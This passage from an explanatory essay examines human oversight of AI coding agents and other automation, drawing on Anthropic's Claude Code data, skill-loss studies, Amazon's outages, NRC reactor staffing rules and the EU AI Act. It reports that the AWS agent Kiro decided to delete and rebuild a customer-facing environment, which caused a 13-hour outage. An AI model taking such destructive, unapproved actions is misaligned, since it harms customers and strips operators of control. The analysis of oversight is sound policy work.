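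Mitchell and colleagues' evidence of lasting skill loss is even further removed from supervising software agents. It comes mainly from older automation, from people writing essays with a chatbot, and from the Polish colonoscopy study, whose result the later Norwegian trial did not reproduce. Such comparisons are reasonable for attention, since people get bored whatever machine they are watching. They are weaker for skill, because supervising code is unlike supervising a chemical plant. A programmer who reads an agent's code closely is practising an important part of the job. Mitchell and colleagues have good reason to worry about programmers who approve code without reading it closely, but "oversight degrades the overseer" is too sweeping a claim about those who do.

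### What users of a coding agent do

Anthropic's data come from Claude Code, its coding agent, which by default asks the user to approve each action. Users can switch to automatic approval. People with fewer than 50 sessions behind them did so in about 20% of sessions, and people with around 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted more. They stopped the agent in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users. (A turn is the stretch of work between the agent starting and stopping.)

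Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving steps in advance to watching and intervening. That counts against the idea that practice simply makes people passive, but experienced users may also set harder tasks, which need more correction. In about 32% of the sampled interruptions, users supplied missing technical context or corrections. In 17%, they interrupted because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. The rates don't show how many errors users missed, so researchers can't estimate *q* without also knowing which turns contained an error.

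The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, which leaves little time for attention to wander. The longest turns, one in every thousand, grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. A programmer who turns on automatic approval for a run that long will probably do something else during it.

People were also less involved in harder work. In the sample from Anthropic's customers, 87% of actions on the simplest tasks had some human involvement, compared with 67% on complex ones. Both figures are probably too high, because Anthropic used Claude to classify the actions, and Claude sometimes found human involvement where there was none.

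The agent can make up for part of this by asking for help. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than people interrupted it. People are better suited to answering questions than to constant watching, but this approach works only when the agent recognises that it is unsure. Waymo's cars had the same limitation when they mistook closed freeway lanes for open ones.

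Anthropic sells the agent it studied. Its figures date from late 2025 and early 2026, before much of the growth that METR measured. Anthropic later reported that Claude Code users averaged 20 hours a week with it, which means many of them now have far more practice supervising the agent than the new users in these figures.

### What programmers learn when AI helps them

A supervisor who never learned to program well cannot use that skill to check an agent's work. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested how AI help affects learning. They recruited 52 programmers who used Python regularly but had never used Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. Everyone had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio. A randomly chosen half could consult an AI assistant capable of writing the full solution. Then everyone took a quiz without AI.

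The AI group averaged about 50% on the quiz and the group without AI about 65%, a difference of 4.15 points out of 27. The paper reports this as 17%, but it is closer to 15 percentage points. The AI group was not significantly faster, partly because some people spent up to 11 minutes writing questions. Four people without AI ran out of time on the second task, while everyone with AI finished it.

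The largest gap was on debugging. Anthropic points out in its summary of the study that a supervisor depends on this ability to understand when code is wrong and why. The group without AI made more errors during the tasks and had to fix them alone, which probably taught them how to debug.

Shen and Tamkin then watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI users into six patterns.

| How people used the AI | People | Average time | Quiz score |
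|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then had it write the code | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Had it find and fix errors repeatedly | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |

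People in the last three rows scored about as well as those without AI, or better. But the groups were tiny, and people chose their own way of working, so stronger programmers may have asked better questions. The experiment also lasted about an hour and used a chat assistant built on GPT-4o, which is now an old model. Shen and Tamkin did not test agents, but they plausibly expect them to reduce learning further because users don't have to think through each question.

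Other studies give mixed results. In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026), students who used AI scored 89% on a coding assessment, and those who didn't scored 69%. Right afterwards, 48% of the AI group could accurately recall a line of their code, compared with 85% of the other group. This suggests that the students who used AI had paid less attention to what they handed in, although forgetting a line matters less than failing to understand it.

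The earlier *Studying the effect of AI Code Generators on Supporting Novice Learners* (2023) found no harm. Beginners who trained with a code generator did slightly better on a test a week later than those who trained without one, although the difference could have been due to chance. The beginners with the generator also had to modify code by hand during training, which may have given them the practice that Shen and Tamkin's delegators missed.

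Non-experimental evidence is harder to interpret. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) reports differences between cohorts of programmers that practising with AI could explain, but its tests do not establish that AI caused them. Together, the studies give employers a reason to monitor how junior programmers use AI, but only a weak reason to forbid it.

### Remedies and their cost in time

Mitchell and colleagues propose changes that agent developers and employers could make. Developers could have users record their own view before showing the agent's recommendation, and require explicit verification before a consequential action. They could group related changes so that a reviewer sees a whole piece of work at once, and have software check whatever does not need judgement. Employers could schedule breaks and rotate reviewers, have people regularly do the work without AI, and stop setting output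 targets that punish careful reading. The reviewer should not be someone who benefits from approving the work.

Few of these remedies are supported by evidence from agents. Recording their own view first did not help the doctors in the heart-sound experiment. The most useful remedy may be to plant errors for reviewers to find, much like mixing known cancers into a screening clinic's images. Airports already test baggage screeners this way. If a reviewer catches 14 of 20 planted errors, *q* is roughly 0.3. The errors have to resemble real ones, and somebody has to make sure none reaches customers. Mitchell and colleagues also warn that measuring reviewers this way is workplace surveillance, which managers could misuse.

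Many of the remedies take up reviewers' time, which is already short. If the five programmers in the earlier example spent one day a week working without AI, they would lose a fifth of their review time, and each of the 400 daily changes would get 2.4 minutes instead of three. An employer who adopts these remedies without hiring more reviewers or limiting the agents' output could make reviews worse. Grouped changes and automatic checks are the exceptions, since they save time.

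Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that a person has to authorise. They add that agents are changing too fast for people to keep up. Anthropic's figures suggest that users do adapt to some extent, but nobody has measured how many errors experienced users catch compared with new ones, so it is not known whether they adapt well.

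### Amazon's outages

In early March 2026, Amazon's shopping site had four serious failures in a week. One lasted about six hours and prevented customers from checking out or seeing prices. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) summarises what the Financial Times and CNBC found in internal documents. A briefing for a meeting about the failures originally listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a pattern of incidents going back months, but somebody deleted the reference before the meeting. Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president in charge, wrote that safeguards for using generative AI were not yet fully established, and promised "controlled friction" for changes to the most important systems.

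Amazon disputed much of the coverage. It said only one of the incidents involved AI tools and none involved code written by AI. In that case, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon called the cause "unrelated to AI" and blamed its own systems for letting the engineer's error spread too far.

That description is hard to accept in full because, by Amazon's own account, the tool gave the engineer wrong advice. But the company is right that wrong advice need not take an online shop offline. The engineer did not catch the AI's error, and nothing limited its effects. The engineer was in the loop and had full authority to reject the advice, but apparently did not know that the source was out of date. The deleted reference suggests that some managers suspected a wider problem, but it does not establish one, since whoever removed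 it may have been correcting a mistake.

Accounts also conflict over what Amazon changed. Techzine's *Amazon calls engineers together after AI-related outages* relays the Financial Times' report that junior and mid-level engineers would need a senior engineer's approval for AI-assisted changes. Amazon says it introduced no such requirement, but confirms that it updated its internal guidance. The Safety Mag's *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages* cites internal documents describing temporary extra checks on about 335 critical retail systems.

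In December 2025, engineers at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, let an agent called Kiro change a system without human intervention. Jacobs reports in *Amazon says AWS AI tools were involved in two outages* that Kiro decided to delete and rebuild the environment for a service that shows customers their costs. The service was down for 13 hours in parts of mainland China. AWS said that the engineer involved had broader permissions than expected and that any tool could have caused the same problem. It then made peer review mandatory and added training on its AI tools.

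Peer review adds a second person, who needs time to check each change. Suppose ten junior engineers each submit eight AI-assisted changes a day to two senior colleagues. At 15 minutes each, the reviews would take 20 hours a day, more than the two reviewers' full working days combined. Amazon had also announced about 30,000 corporate job cuts between October and January. Some engineers told the Financial Times that they were handling more urgent incidents as a result, but Amazon denied that the cuts had increased disruptions.

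Amazon had reportedly set a goal for 80% of its developers to use AI for coding at least weekly. In November 2026, Bishop's *Amazon rewrites its software engineering playbook for an era when AI writes the code* reported that the company's new guidelines stress results for customers over how much engineers use AI. This change removes one incentive to accept an agent's work too readily, though it is too early to tell whether the site has become more reliable.

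### Rating the agent and the reviewer together

Employers who cannot review everything need a way to decide what to review. Chatrath and colleagues, whose clinical audits appeared earlier, propose a method called READY (Reliable Enterprise Agent Deployment). It rates an agent together with a rule for when people step in, as follows:

1. The organisation defines what counts as success, how reliable the results must be, and what the agent and its reviewers cost.
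2. The agent works through a set of sample cases, and evaluators score the results.
3. The organisation compares possible review rules on these results and picks the cheapest one that meets its target.
4. It fixes that rule and tests it on new cases.

The organisation looks for the rule π with the lowest cost *C*(π) whose reliability *R*(π) is at least the target *Y*. If no rule meets the target, the agent does not qualify. The final rating includes the reliability, the share of work that people must review, and the cost.

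In a hypothetical example, two agents each get 200 of 1,000 cases wrong. A rule sends each agent's 300 least-confident cases to a reviewer, who corrects 90% of the errors in them and introduces none.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Errors in the 300 reviewed cases | 150 | 90 |
| Errors corrected | 135 | 81 |
| Errors left | 65 | 119 |
| Reliability | 93.5% | 88.1% |

The two agents are equally accurate on their own, but agent A's confidence predicts its mistakes better. Agent A therefore meets a 92% target with this rule, while agent B needs more review.

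If agent A's reviewers grow tired and correct only 60% of the errors they see, they fix 90 errors instead of 135, and reliability drops to 89%. The system no longer meets its target, even though the agent and the rule have not changed. READY relies on a model of how well people review, so a rating holds only while the reviewers perform as modelled. The organisation could check this by planting errors, and should repeat the test whenever the workload changes substantially.

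The clinical results also depend on such assumptions. If clinicians corrected every error they saw, reviewing a random 12% of GPT-5.4's audits would be enough to reach the 76% target on average, but the chosen rule sent them 39.2%. READY can require more than a correct verdict, leave a margin for statistical uncertainty or allow for reviewers' mistakes, each of which would increase the share. The results are reasonable for comparing agents under the same assumptions, but not for estimating how much supervision an agent needs in general.

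READY is easiest to use for reviewing finished work, because researchers can try different rules on saved results. Stopping or redirecting an agent, the supervisor's third job, takes the most work to rate. It changes what the agent does next, so researchers have to run or simulate the work again for each rule.

### Limits and automatic checks instead of approval

Some engineers would rather remove most approvals than try to keep people alert for them. An employer can instead give an agent permission to read customer data but not delete it, let it work on a separate copy of a system, and have software test every change before release. Anthropic partly agrees. It argues that rules requiring people to approve every action "will create friction without necessarily producing safety benefits", and that people should instead be able to monitor agents and intervene.

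The case for technical limits is strong because they don't depend on a person staying alert. Both of Amazon's explanations support it, since AWS blamed excessive permissions in December and the retail business blamed systems that let an error spread in March. Limits could also make the remaining approvals rare enough for people to give each one attention. Anthropic classified only 0.8% of the actions in its sample as irreversible. At that rate, a programmer who now approves 100 actions a day would see fewer than one a day if only irreversible actions needed approval.

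That figure needs some caution because Anthropic judged each action separately, and a series of reversible actions can do damage that is hard to undo. An action can also be reversible and still disruptive, as when Kiro deleted an environment that took hours to restore. The employer would have to list disruptive actions as well as irreversible ones.

Automatic checks can also find errors that people would miss. *Project C2* (Brooker, 2026) describes an AWS technique that combines AI with automated reasoning, which uses mathematical logic to establish what a program can and cannot do. The technique finds and fixes rare bugs in open-source software, including some that the most advanced AI models miss. A reviewer with three minutes per change would have little chance of finding these bugs.

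But a check can only test for what somebody has specified. If the online shop's tests require one charge per order but don't cover refunds, code that mishandles refunds will pass. An agent that misunderstands a request may write both the wrong code and tests that the code passes. Mitchell and colleagues add that nobody can list every sequence of actions a flexible agent might take, so testing before release cannot cover them all. They favour automatic checks too, but as a supplement to people. For routine approvals, replacing people seems better, because a person who approves every request adds little.

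People would still have to decide what the agent should do, set its limits, approve the few actions with serious consequences and investigate failures that no check was designed to catch. Anthropic's data include many examples of the first task. When Claude Code stopped by itself, it did so most often to offer the user a choice between approaches (35% of stops), and another 13% of stops were to clarify a vague or incomplete request. Better agents will settle more of these questions from context, but not those on which the user has yet to form a preference.

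Investigating an unfamiliar failure is the hardest of these tasks to stay ready for. It comes up rarely, often during an outage, and requires the debugging skill that suffered most in Shen and Tamkin's experiment. An agent may do much of the diagnosis, but if the agent caused the failure, a person has to be able to judge its explanation. Employers who drop routine approvals could use some of the time they save to have junior programmers find and fix faults without AI.

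## Rules that require a prepared operator

A software company can largely decide for itself how many people review its AI agents' work and how to train them, but at US nuclear power stations the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) controls how many licensed people must be on each shift and how they qualify. The European Union's AI Act also requires competent people to oversee some AI systems, but it sets almost no numerical requirements, and most of its oversight duties do not apply yet.

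### Reactor control rooms

The American staffing numbers date from the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. Operators misread the effects of a stuck-open valve and cut back the emergency cooling, and part of the reactor core melted. Before the accident, according to NRC's *Interim Staff Guidance Augmenting NUREG-1791* (2026), a plant needed one licensed person at the controls and a senior operator on site or on call. A senior operator may both work the controls and direct other operators.

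In 1983 the NRC set minimum staffing levels for each shift at a nuclear plant. A plant with one running reactor needs two senior operators and two operators. A plant with two running reactors needs two senior operators and three operators if the reactors share a control room, or three senior operators and four operators if they have separate control rooms.

These rules are precise enough for an inspector to detect very small breaches. NRC's *Information Notice No. 95-23* describes a supervisor who left a control room without the required senior operator for about 40 seconds. At the Byron plant in Illinois in 1993, the only senior operator in the control room left to look into an equipment problem, and nobody replaced him for about 22 minutes. The other operators did not realise this until a colleague called the control room. Requiring a minimum number of operators therefore doesn't guarantee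 that they will be present, though it lets a regulator establish that somebody was missing.

Each operator also needs a licence for a particular plant and must pass a written examination and a practical test to get it. US federal regulations define a "plant-referenced simulator" as one that models the plant's systems and consoles and lets trainees use that plant's procedures. The Navy had no comparable safeguard when it lent sailors to the USS John S. McCain who had learned on different steering controls.

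Operators must requalify through a practical test every year and a written examination at least every two years. To keep a licence active, they must normally work at least seven eight-hour or five twelve-hour shifts every three months. Those who fall short need 40 hours of supervised work before they can resume the job alone. Other rules limit working hours. These requirements address skill decay and fatigue, but operators who pass the tests can still miss a fault, as the reactor crew in Chang's simulator exercise did.

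This system is expensive. NRC reviewers normally look for enough licensed people to fill five shift rotations, so a plant with four on each shift needs at least 20. A large power station can afford that much more easily than a very small reactor serving a mine or a remote town.

### Reactors designed to be safe without an operator

The NRC's newer rules, Part 53, let a company propose its own minimum staffing, because numbers based on large water-cooled reactors could require too many or too few people at a different kind of plant. The rules are optional and took effect on 29 April 2026, according to Hogan Lovells' *NRC finalizes new licensing framework for advanced reactors*.

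eCFR's *General staffing, training, personnel qualifications, and human factors requirements* divides plants into two classes. An "interaction-dependent" plant relies on people to keep it safe, and its operators still need individual licences. A "self-reliant" plant has to meet five criteria, set out in eCFR's *Facility licensees for self-reliant-mitigation facilities*:

1. The plant meets its safety limits without counting on any human action to control an accident.
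2. A risk assessment shows that it would also deal acceptably with each analysed event without human action.
3. An analysis of the plant's functions shows that none of those needed for safety depends on a person.
4. The plant's response relies only on features that credible human mistakes cannot disable, and that do not need a person to take over when equipment fails.
5. No important human action is needed to provide an adequate extra layer of defence.

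Under the earlier formula, a plant that meets these criteria is safe enough even if the operator corrects nothing (*q* = 1). The fourth criterion also limits the damage if an operator wrongly interferes, which has probability *r*. These criteria are a demanding version of Bainbridge's advice to automate the response to failures that people cannot handle, and Uber's test car would have fallen far short of them.

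Even a self-reliant nuclear plant needs operators. eCFR's *Generally licensed reactor operators* grants a general licence to anyone employed in a post that may involve working the plant's controls, so these operators need no individual licence from the NRC. But eCFR's *Generally licensed reactor operator training, examination, and proficiency programs* requires the company to train and examine them under NRC-approved programmes. The training must include practice on the plant's controls or a simulator. Anyone who fails a requalification examination must stop doing the job until they pass a retake. The company proposes how often to hold these examinations.

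One reason to examine operators whose actions the plant does not need is that the five criteria cover only events that engineers have thought to analyse. eCFR's *Defining, fulfilling, and maintaining the role of personnel in ensuring safe operations* therefore requires enough operators to monitor the reactors continually, and a way for them to start a shutdown immediately from wherever they are. eCFR's *Facility licensee requirements* also gives them the unusual authority to approve breaking a licence condition in an emergency, if the public needs immediate protection and no permitted action would clearly provide it.

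Bainbridge's irony applies strongly to this job, because an operator could spend a whole career at such a plant without facing a serious fault. The company must have a programme to maintain operators' proficiency and restore it if it lapses. The rules are only months old, so nobody yet knows how well that will work.

Automation can fully replace a person in some other tasks at these plants. For example, a plant may automatically adjust its output to match electricity demand, as long as either an operator or an automated control system can immediately refuse an unsafe request.

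### What a company must show to use fewer people

A company whose plant does rely on operators has to justify its staffing plan with evidence. The NRC's guidance tells reviewers to check the following:

- what people will have to do in each operating condition, including emergencies with a heavy workload
- which functions belong to people and which to automation
- whether any job has conflicting duties, such as keeping an overview of the plant while working its controls
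- whether people can travel or respond quickly enough
- whether tests confirm that the proposed crew can do the work

The NRC has already accepted a smaller crew on evidence of this kind. After Three Mile Island, it required an engineer on each shift, called a shift technical advisor, to help diagnose unusual events. It later let NuScale, a developer of small reactors, drop the dedicated post. It based that decision partly on a test of the control room crew and an analysis of the crew's tasks. NuScale's reactor design also relied less on operators' actions and left ample time to call for help.

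Under Part 53, operators must still be able to consult someone with engineering expertise when a situation falls outside their training and procedures. The engineer can work off site and serve several plants of similar design. The NRC has found a response time of up to ten minutes acceptable. Off-site engineers need data similar to the crew's and two means of communication, chosen so that a single event is unlikely to disable both.

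Like Waymo's shared pool of remote assistants, an engineer who serves several plants could get too many requests at once if a storm or grid failure affects several of them. The guidance requires a workload analysis for this arrangement, and that analysis should include such an event. A delay also matters less at a reactor that can stay safe for hours without help than for a car blocking a junction.

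A harder problem is that figures on human error in very small reactors are scarce, as Radziszewski and Sakurahara found. A self-reliant plant depends less on such figures because its safety case does not rely on human actions. But its designers have to show that the automatic and passive safety features are reliable enough by themselves, with little operating experience to draw on.

The rules may soon change again. National Law Review's *NRC Proposes New Licensing Framework for Microreactors* describes proposed rules for reactors with up to 10 tonnes of nuclear fuel. They would limit the radiation dose at the site boundary in an accident to 1 rem, about what an American receives from natural sources in three years. Limiting the harm from a failure makes a less reliable operator tolerable. The NRC asked for comments by 15 June 2026 on remote and autonomous operation. On 1 July it proposed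 a 553-page revision of its reactor licensing rules, including the older ones. Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* reports that NRC chairman Ho Nieh hoped the commission would review a final version around the end of 2026 or early in 2027.

### Three duties in the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, covers far more varied work. It bans a few practices, and among the systems it allows, the strictest rules apply to those it classes as "high-risk", which include software that screens job applicants and AI that controls a safety function in a product. The Act distinguishes the provider, usually the company that develops a system, from the deployer, the organisation that uses it. Three of its articles deal with preparing people.

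**Article 4** concerns AI literacy, the knowledge that staff need to use AI sensibly. It applies to providers and deployers of all AI systems, not only high-risk ones. The original version required them to do their best to ensure that staff had sufficient AI literacy.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, watch for faults and interpret its output. They must also be able to disregard or reverse that output, and to stop the system safely. Providers must enable overseers to remain aware of automation bias.

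Article 26, in the 2024 text, requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the necessary support. It covers parts of readiness that a provider cannot build into software.

A company cannot avoid these duties by adding a human reviewer and calling the AI an assistant. Mondaq's *EU AI Act* reports that the European Commission's draft guidelines, published in May 2026, treat human involvement as irrelevant to whether a system is high-risk. Human oversight is one of the requirements that a high-risk system must meet.

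### What changed in 2026

In July 2026 the EU weakened Article 4 and postponed the other two duties. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) now requires providers and deployers to "take measures to support the development of AI literacy" among their staff, but they do not have to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. The stated reasons are that a strict duty did not suit every organisation and burdened companies, particularly smaller ones.

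| Duty | Who has it | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Support AI literacy (Article 4) | Providers and deployers of any AI system | Since 2 February 2025, with the weaker wording since 27 July 2026 |
| Design for oversight (Article 14) | Providers of high-risk systems | From 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products |
| Assign competent overseers (Article 26) | Deployers of high-risk systems | The same dates as Article 14 |

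In December 2026, only the literacy duty applies. The Act does not yet require a company that uses AI to screen job applicants to assign a competent overseer, although other laws, such as data protection laws, may require some human involvement.

The EU delayed because the technical standards that would tell providers how to comply were late, as were the national authorities responsible for supervision. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system?* (2026) found in May that most of the standards were still in preparation. Three were available as drafts for public comment, on risk management, cybersecurity and quality management, but none of these is specifically about human oversight.

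Many systems will be exempt from the duties for longer. If a provider sells one unit of a high-risk system before the relevant date, it can keep selling the same model under the old rules until it significantly changes the design. The exemption also covers deployers of those systems. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design doesn't change. An employer could therefore use an older hiring system for years without having to assign a competent overseer under Article 26.

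The amendments also moved machinery, such as industrial robots, out of the Act's main high-risk rules. The Commission must add the design requirements, including those on human oversight, to the separate law on machinery by August 2028. It does not have to carry over Article 26, so the duty to choose competent overseers with enough authority could disappear for these machines. Workplace safety laws may still require employers to train the people who run them.

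### What the Act leaves unmeasured

The AI Act covers most of the same parts of readiness as the nuclear rules, but it rarely gives an inspector anything to count or test.

| Part of readiness | US nuclear rules | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Presence | A fixed or approved number of people on each shift | Somebody must have the job of oversight, usually with no minimum number |
| Time | The company analyses response times and workload | No minimum time for each decision |
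| Competence | Examinations and regular retests | "Necessary" competence and training, with no set test |
| Attention | Limits on working hours, and a person at the controls | Awareness of automation bias, but no limit on workload |
| Information | Specified displays, including whether important valves are open | Output and limits that the overseer can understand |
| Authority | Power to shut down the reactor and, in an emergency, to depart from the licence | Power to reject the output and stop the system |

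The requirement to display valve positions shows how specific a rule can become after an accident. At Three Mile Island, a control-room light showed that the system had signaled a valve to close, and operators took this to mean that the valve was closed.

Suppose a company's AI screens 600 job applications a day and one trained employee oversees its decisions for seven and a half hours. That leaves 45 seconds for each application, even without breaks. A court could decide that the employee lacks the "necessary support", but the Act contains no figure the company could check beforehand. California requires robotaxi companies to answer emergency officials within 30 seconds, which is much easier to check.

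For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features, the Act normally requires at least two competent people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for some police, border and asylum work. Even two people may make the same mistake if they see the same misleading information, as happened with the Patriot batteries.

The Act's vagueness is partly reasonable. It covers systems as different as hiring programs and border control, and no single staffing ratio could suit both, whereas American nuclear plants are much more alike. But Part 53 shows that a regulator can demand evidence without setting the staffing ratio. A similar rule could require deployers to state how many decisions each overseer will handle, how long a proper check takes, and what share of planted errors overseers catch at that pace. Future standards or guidelines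 could add such requirements without a change to the Act, though voluntary standards would be weaker than a licence condition.

### Human Readiness Levels

The Human Readiness Level scale deals with an earlier stage, when engineers are still developing a system. The Human Factors and Ergonomics Society, a US professional body, published it in 2021 as the standard ANSI/HFES 400-2021. Its nine levels correspond to the nine technology readiness levels that NASA and the US military use to rate how mature a technology is. In simplified form, they are:

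| Level | Technology readiness | Human readiness |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Researchers have reported the basic principles | Researchers have reported relevant facts about human abilities and behaviour |
| 2 | Engineers have a concept and possible uses | Engineers have concepts and guidelines for human use |
| 3 | Experiments support the concept | Engineers have set requirements for human performance |
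| 4 | Components work in a laboratory | Engineers have modelled the design and tested parts of the task |
| 5 | Components work in realistic conditions | People have tried prototypes in simulations of parts of the task |
| 6 | A prototype works in realistic conditions | The design for human use is mature and works in a detailed simulation or a real setting |
| 7 | A prototype works where people will use it | Representative users have tested the design there |
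| 8 | The finished system has passed its tests | Representative users have tested the finished system, and it has approval for use |
| 9 | The system has succeeded in real use | People have used it successfully across its intended range, with their performance monitored |

The ratings for technology readiness and human readiness should rise together. If the technology reaches level 7 while human readiness is still at level 4, the machine may work well, but nobody has established that its users can operate it. For example, Patriot had been used in combat by 1991, but by the 2003 war no test had shown whether its crews could catch its classification errors.

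Despite its name, the scale rates how ready a technology is for people to use, without assessing its operators. A console could reach level 9 and still be assigned to a sailor who has never used it. A good crew might also manage with a poor design. An employer therefore needs separate evidence about the operators on duty, which a nuclear licence is meant to provide.

Applying the scale to AI is harder because the finished system may keep changing. A developer can update a model after representative users have tested it, and the new version may make different mistakes. The monitoring at level 9 could help detect this, but a major update should also require repeating earlier tests with users. An engineer who keeps the old rating assumes that users can catch the new mistakes as reliably as the old ones.

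Browne and Bailey (2025), in *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty*, raise a similar objection to using technology readiness levels for military AI. An AI could reach level 7 with a successful demonstration, then fail on inputs unlike those in its training data. They propose five criteria instead: alignment with commanders' goals and rules, confidence justified by tests, governance, data readiness and human readiness.

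Browne and Bailey's version of human readiness does concern the people. It covers whether users understand what the AI can and cannot do, whether procedures explain how to use its advice, and whether clear rules state when a person must intervene. A system has to meet a minimum standard on all five criteria, so excellent data could not make up for untrained users. They also warn that an AI that was ready when the military deployed it can become unready, for example after retraining. Their framework is a proposal, and its value would depend on how strictly the military set the minimum standards.

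### Can a duty to oversee do harm?

Ben Green, a researcher on government algorithms, argues that laws requiring human oversight can make matters worse. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Green reviewed 41 policies and concluded that people are mostly unable to do the oversight the policies expect of them. Green also argues that the promise of oversight legitimises flawed algorithms that governments perhaps should not use at all, creates a false sense of security, and lets agencies and vendors shift responsibility to the person who was supposed to catch the error.

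A 2016 court case shows how judges' discretion might legitimise an algorithm. The Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider scores at sentencing from COMPAS, a commercial program that estimates whether a defendant will reoffend. The company kept the program's method secret. The court relied partly on judges' freedom to disagree with the score, but that freedom is a weak safeguard if they cannot tell when the score is wrong.

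Experiments like those with doctors give Green's first criticism good support, but it is too broad as a general rule, since Swedish radiologists resisted many of the AI's warnings and some Patriot officers held their fire. The second criticism is harder to prove, because a review of policies cannot show that governments would have rejected the algorithms if nobody had promised oversight. The AI Act also requires providers to manage risks and test accuracy, so it doesn't rely on oversight alone. Article 26 places its duty on the organisation, not on the individual overseer, but prosecutors can still charge an individual after an accident, as happened to Rafaela Vasquez.

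More recently, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) try to specify what would make oversight effective in *Keeping an Eye on AI*. They accept much of the criticism, warning that badly designed oversight gives people responsibility for preventing harm without the power to do so, and that in some situations oversight may not be humanly possible. Their framework treats oversight as a separate job with its own goals, staff, tools and organisation. The staff need suitable knowledge and motivation, enough time, enough understanding to see that something is wrong, and enough control to change it.

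They also divide the job among several people. Suppose a hospital uses AI to look for bleeding in brain scans:

- **Real-time oversight:** a radiologist corrects an error in one patient's report.
- **Systemic oversight:** developers watch results across many patients and retrain the AI if it gets worse.
- **Compliance oversight:** a compliance officer uses patient reports to enforce legal and contractual duties, and can order retraining.

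The heart-sound experiment supports this division, because few participants noticed the AI's performance declining, while someone tracking its results could have seen it early. This kind of oversight depends less on one tired or hurried person.

Gaube and colleagues answer Green's first criticism better than the second. An organisation could fill in their template, name an overseer for every layer and still use an algorithm that treats people unfairly. A detailed oversight plan might even make such a system look more respectable. Their best safeguard against this is to judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely or less severe, which an organisation can test.

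Green would require that test before a government agency adopts an algorithm. The agency would have to justify using the algorithm at all and present evidence that people can oversee it as planned, and the public would then review the case. The NRC requires something similar of a company that wants a smaller control room crew. Reviewing every piece of government software this way would be slow and costly, but the requirement is much easier to defend for a program that influences prison sentences.
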